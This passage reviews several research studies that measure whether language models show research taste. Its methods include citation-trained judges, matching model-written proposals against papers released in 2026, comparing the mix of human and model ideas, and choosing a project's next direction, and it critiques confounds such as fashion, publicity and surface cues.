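They converted this error into a score out of 100 and tested each model in four ways: with only the title, abstract and some identifying details; with web search; with nine tools that query databases of scientific papers; and with both web search and the tools. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

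| Model | No tools | Web search | Database tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.1 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27.6 | 32.7 | 47.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.2 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 |

Without tools, no model scored above 30.2, and the models tended to rate articles too highly, as in Gong and colleagues' test. Web search changed little. The database tools helped most models, some greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with them because it began rating most articles far too low.

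However, the models did not become better judges with the tools, which return the citation count, the journal, the number of authors and the authors' countries. These data account for more than half of the formula's weight, so a model that improves with the tools has looked up much of the answer. On conceptual innovation, semantic novelty and disruptiveness, the measures closest to whether an idea is new, the models' scores barely correlated with the formula's, with or without tools. It is unclear whether the models or the formula is wrong, since the formula's count of an article's topics may not measure innovation either.

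Gao and colleagues also don't report how well a judge would do if it gave every article the average score, about 53. Models are graded on how close their scores are to the formula's, so that judge might do fairly well without reading the articles.

### Taste, or visibility and fashion

All three projects treat the scientific community's response as the standard of taste, but that response also depends on factors other than taste. People cite what they have heard of, so a paper from a famous laboratory has an advantage. A paper on a fashionable subject has more potential readers who will need to cite something like it. Models may already lean towards popular ideas before being trained on citations, and that training could strengthen the tendency. In SciMuse, by contrast, research group leaders found ideas built on popular concepts slightly less interesting.

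Tong and colleagues respond with two controls. The first uses 541 pairs in which both papers have the same computer science professor as an author and come from the same subject category and three-month period. The second uses 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, as measured by embeddings. On these pairs, training still raised both Qwen3 models' accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The gains on the main test were 13.0 points for the larger model and 19.2 for the smaller. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from cues that the matching removed, but the matched pairs could also just be harder.

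These controls make it unlikely that the judge only learned to recognize famous authors or popular fields. But a professor's two papers can still differ in co-authors, venue and publicity, and two papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are. Neither control separates surveys and datasets from papers with new ideas. The larger problem is that both controls change which papers the judge compares but still treat the more cited paper as the better one. They can show that the judge predicts citations without certain shortcuts, but not that the more cited paper had the better idea.

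The test on online attention has a similar problem. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that the judge's taste carries over to another measure, but the score counts mentions in places such as news and social media, so a judge that had learned to predict publicity would do well on it. They acknowledge that the score does not measure scientific quality. The benchmark *SciImpact* (2026) covers awards, patents, and the use of code and datasets, as well as citations and media coverage. Patents and use by others are somewhat better signs that an idea was worth pursuing, though people are also more likely to use code from a well-known laboratory.

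Another limit is that Tong and colleagues define impact over the long term but counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. They acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge trained on early citations would learn to pass over such papers, the ones for which taste would be most valuable.

Training on journal decisions avoids the delay but lets a model take other shortcuts. Each journal publishes on certain subjects in a certain style, so a model can learn which subjects go with which tier. Gong and colleagues' lowest tier includes journals that don't really belong to the field, and their sociology list includes tourism and hospitality journals. A model could often guess the tier of a pitch about hotels without judging its merit. The psychology list includes several journals that mainly publish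 reviews of earlier research, which might partly explain the 85.5%.

Gong and colleagues argue that if such surface cues were enough, the untrained models would have used them too. That doesn't follow, because only the trained models were shown which subjects go with which tier in their scheme. When the prompt included lists of journals, the leading models matched pitches to journals by topic and style, so the cues were present, although the trained models still did better.

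The researchers also tested shorter pitches of 40 to 60 words, to remove clues in the writing. The trained GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model's fell further, from 57.5% to 33.3%. The short pitches still name the subject, so the test can't rule out that the models relied on subject matter. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% accuracy in the other seven fields, depending on the model. A general sense of what makes a good question should have carried over better.

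In management, training on articles from 2015 to 2020 gave 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for training on recent ones. Changes in standards or fashions could explain the drop. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work and dominant ways of thinking.

Both records also leave out most of the choices that matter to a system looking for new research. They contain only projects that somebody finished and wrote up, and every article in the journal data was published. Researchers drop many ideas after a day's thought or a failed first experiment, and neither record includes them. A model trained on these records has little chance to learn the early signs that a project will fail.

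## Model research choices compared with what researchers went on to do

Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models come up with the same research ideas as researchers. They gave models a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people in the field released between January and August 2026.

The benchmark's four fields are machine-learning systems (the engineering that makes models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions) and automated research. For each field, Zhong and colleagues chose 20 to 22 landmark papers by hand and followed citations outward from them to collect between 30,264 and 94,674 earlier papers. They used papers from 2026 as the record of what people chose to work on, with between 1,136 (automated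 research) and 5,188 (machine-learning systems) per field.

Zhong and colleagues used language models as agents to write proposals. Each agent could search the earlier papers, take notes and revise its draft, and had at most 20 steps per proposal. There were four kinds of agent. Unguided agents received only a definition of the field, and topic agents also received a topic. Map agents received a list of the most common tasks and methods in the field's 2025 papers, with the share of papers that used each. Peer agents received a topic and could read proposals that other agents had written in an earlier round. Each of six models wrote 300 proposals for every kind of agent in every field, and further runs brought the total to more than 90,000.

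### Scoring a match

Zhong and colleagues compare documents by what they cite and by the ideas they contain. For citations, they measure how much two reference lists overlap:

overlap = (papers that both documents cite) / (papers that at least one of them cites)

Suppose one human paper cites A, B, C and D, and another cites E and F. One proposal cites A and B, and another cites A, B and C. The proposals' best overlaps with a human paper are 2/4 and 3/4, an average of 0.625. The human papers' best overlaps with a proposal are 3/4 and 0, an average of 0.375, because no proposal cites E or F. The score combines the two averages so that it stays low if either one is low:

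citation matching = 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 / (0.625 + 0.375) ≈ 0.47

Citation diversity is higher when proposals cite enough papers and don't cite the same ones. In the example, the human papers cite three papers on average. One proposal cites two papers and the other cites three, so they score 2/3 and 3/3, which average 0.83. Together they make five citations to three different papers, a ratio of 3/5, or 0.6. The diversity score is 0.83 × 0.6, or 0.5.

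To compare ideas, a language model summarizes each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, the program finds the five most similar proposals, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges under each heading whether any of them says substantially the same thing. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more:

weight = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper under that heading)

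In machine-learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers share a problem with one of their closest neighbours, so the problem heading has a weight of 1.8. Only 4% share an approach, so the approach heading has a weight of 4.6. If the proposals match a human paper's type, problem and motivation but not its approach or plan, they earn a little over a quarter of the possible score for that paper. Idea diversity applies the same judgments within a set of proposals. It is 1 minus the weighted share of headings under which a proposal repeats another one.

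The raw scores are low even for people. Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers in machine-learning systems with one another and got scores of 20.8% for citation matching and 13.6% for idea matching. They call these scores the human level and report the models' scores as a share of it.

### How close the models came

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. No combination of model, field and agent reached half the human level on either measure.

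Extra guidance changed how widely the models read but hardly brought their choices closer to the researchers'. When agents had a topic, four of the six models cited work up to three times as diverse as the human papers did, but no set of proposals contained ideas as varied as those in the papers. The map agents had the most information about the field as a whole, but their citations matched the human papers' worst in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and field.

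Two of the six models finished training before 2026, so their training data can't have included the papers they were asked to anticipate. These two reached 26% of the human level on matching ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models, whose training data may have included some of the papers. This makes it unlikely that papers in the training data inflated the scores.

The comparison with the human level favours people, because each 2026 paper can match any of thousands of other papers but only 300 proposals. The gap was smallest in automated research, the field with the fewest papers. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that models follow a community most closely when it has the least to choose from, but the difference in numbers probably explains part of why the gap was smaller there. To test the effect of the number of proposals, they had two of the models write as many as there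 were human papers, 3.8 to 17 times more than before. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Shared problems and missing approaches

Zhong and colleagues then looked at which parts of an idea the models missed. The table gives the share of 2026 papers in machine-learning systems that had a match under each heading. Both models' proposals come from topic agents.

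| Heading | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Both models matched researchers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. People show the same pattern, since two researchers can easily share a problem without solving it the same way, so the models' figures are meaningful only relative to the human figures. Llama 4 Scout reached 35% of the human figure for problems and 22% for approaches, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 6% and 3%.

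One of the paper's examples concerns a type of language model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each word. On a small device, most experts have to stay in storage that is slow to read. A 2026 paper describes retraining the component that picks the experts so that it picks recently used ones more often. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote one proposal with much the same solution, and another that leaves the model unchanged, uses the topic of the prompt to predict which experts will be needed, and fetches them early. The second proposal counts as not matching the 2026 paper's approach, although nothing in the comparison suggests that it would work less well.

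Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community works on but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. Their other evidence comes from labelling each document with its tasks and methods. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's peer agents missed only 5.5% of the human papers' use of task labels and 8.9% of their use of method labels. But they missed about half of the task-method combinations, even though their proposals had twice as many combinations per document as the papers.

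The conclusion is too generous to the models, at least to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its topic agents almost never reached the approaches in machine-learning systems, but they also missed more than 98% of the problems. The labels are too broad to show this, since two documents can share the task "agent benchmarking" and the method "benchmark construction" and have almost nothing else in common. Benchmark construction also made up 27% of the unguided agents' method labels, compared with 7% for the human papers.

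### Taste or conformity

A benchmark that scores agreement with a research community rewards agents for proposing what everyone else is about to do, whether or not the work is worth doing. It gives no credit for an excellent idea that nobody else has. Goodhart's law suggests that a model trained to raise its score would learn to predict what most researchers will do.

Zhong and colleagues accept much of this. They use "research taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community makes out of many plausible ones, and say that a close match with those choices does not by itself imply good research. They defend the measure by arguing that releasing a paper is a human decision, so even a weak paper marks a direction that somebody thought worth pursuing.

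But a community's choices also depend on things other than taste. The 2026 papers in automated research repeated the earlier literature more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals did (10.3% against 4.2% to 6.3%, scored the same way as idea matching), which Zhong and colleagues attribute partly to groups continuing their own projects. A group that releases two related papers in 2026 could raise the human level in the same way. Some of the 2026 authors also had help from language models, so agreement between models and papers could rise in future years even if the models' taste doesn't improve.

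Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 people with reviewing experience to find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or just weaker ideas. The reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which, and each document received two reviews. Half of the proposals matched a 2026 paper on at least the problem, and half matched none. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with 48 documents in each row.

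| Documents | Overall rating | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that a proposal matched | 50.0 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers that no proposal matched | 49.0 | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Reviewers rated the proposals below the papers on every measure. They expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions, not missed opportunities.

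The review partly supports that conclusion, because it makes it unlikely that most unmatched proposals were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. But an average can't rule out a few very good ones, which matter most for a system that explores new ideas. The reviewers also presumably share the community's expectations, so they could undervalue an unfashionable idea for the same reason the community did not pursue it. Nobody carried out the proposals, and Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings before the work was done poorly predicted their ratings afterwards.

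The large gap in expected success may also exist because reviewers read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, as the one on reusing experts does. The reviewers could also often tell where a document came from. They labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so any dislike of machine-written research would have lowered the proposals' scores.

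The review also casts doubt on matching as a measure of quality. Matched proposals scored only 1.3 points higher than unmatched ones on overall rating and 0.4 points higher on contribution. Comparing the models gives stronger grounds for doubt. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few but had the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, but the gap between these two is large. Matching may be a poor measure of quality because vague proposals are easier to match on problem and motivation.

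### Comparing kinds of ideas

A less demanding test is whether models produce the same mix of ideas as people, even if the individual ideas differ. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine model setups, each of which proposed its own idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven categories by the kind of gap they addressed and seven by the kind of method they used.

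Of the human ideas, 12.1% set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix of research gaps, but more than a third of its ideas would have had to change category to match it.

This test does not penalize a model for having an unusual idea, so it largely avoids the conformity problem. But it has another bias, because the models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages them to propose a connection. The researchers who wrote the human papers had no such instruction, and Chen and colleagues worked out the sources of those papers afterwards.

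The classifying model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas about as highly as people's for how precisely they identified the obstacle they addressed, with averages of 2.60 and 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3. So a model can write specific, sensible proposals that cover only a narrow range, and rating each idea separately would not reveal the narrowness.

### Choosing the next step in a project

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what its agents wrote, although their total running time had reached 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour.

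*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested this kind of decision on 19 machine-learning papers released between December 2025 and February 2026. Given each paper's research goal, the hypotheses already tested and the main results, a model chose which of two directions the project should pursue next. One direction came from the paper's own suggestions for future work, and the other from a similar paper's. Like matching, this measures agreement with the paper's suggestions, not the quality of the choice. Researchers do not always follow their own suggestions, and Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that the alternative could be the better choice.

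Eight models each saw 80 pairs of directions in both orders. A model counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times. If it chose the alternative both times, Trehan and Chopra called this a stable divergence. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the share of all 160 questions on which the model chose the authors' direction.

| Model | Authors' direction both times | Alternative both times | Changed with the order | Authors' direction, all questions |
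|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
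| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

With only 80 pairs, each figure for agreement with the authors is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

Trehan and Chopra also ran a small pilot with ten people, who chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers, or 61.1%. The last column is the fairer comparison for this figure, and the models average 64% there, about the same as the people. The first column counts a model as agreeing with the authors only if it does so in both orders, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%.

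Even that comparison is rough, because people answered questions about only 23 of the 80 pairs. They could choose how many questions to answer and decline any they thought were unclear, which they did 13 times. Most had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, so the pilot is weak evidence of how experienced researchers would choose.

A program without taste could also do well by always choosing the direction closer to the project description, as measured by embeddings. It would pick the researchers' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), more often than any of the models did. The models don't seem to have relied on this closeness. When they chose the alternative both times, the researchers' direction was the closer one in 77% of cases, about the same as the 80% across all pairs.

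The models' disagreements with the authors were fairly robust. When Trehan and Chopra changed the prompt in three ways, the models kept between 67% and 81% of their stable disagreements. Most of the rest came to depend on the order of the options. In another version of the prompt, seven of the models were asked to predict which direction the authors would choose. If the models knew the authors' preferences but had different ones, many of their answers should have flipped. Only 7% did, so the models apparently expected the authors to make the same choices they had.

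The models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. Their 169 stable divergences fell on 45 pairs, compared with about 73 if the models had diverged independently at the same rates. This fits the similarity that the Artificial Hivemind study found in what models write, but it would also happen if some alternatives were better than the authors' suggestions or if some questions were misleading.

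When the models' choices differed from the authors' suggestions, they often favored scaling and generalization, meaning tests of an existing method on more domains, at larger sizes or under harder conditions. In 47 of the 169 cases, a model chose this kind of direction when the authors had suggested a different kind. The reverse happened in only nine. For example, researchers who had developed a new training method wanted to build it into existing software, but GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed this as engineering and chose to test how well the method generalizes.

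This is weak evidence of a general preference. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of direction was available. Up to eight models can also diverge on the same pair, so the 47 cases may come from a small number of projects.
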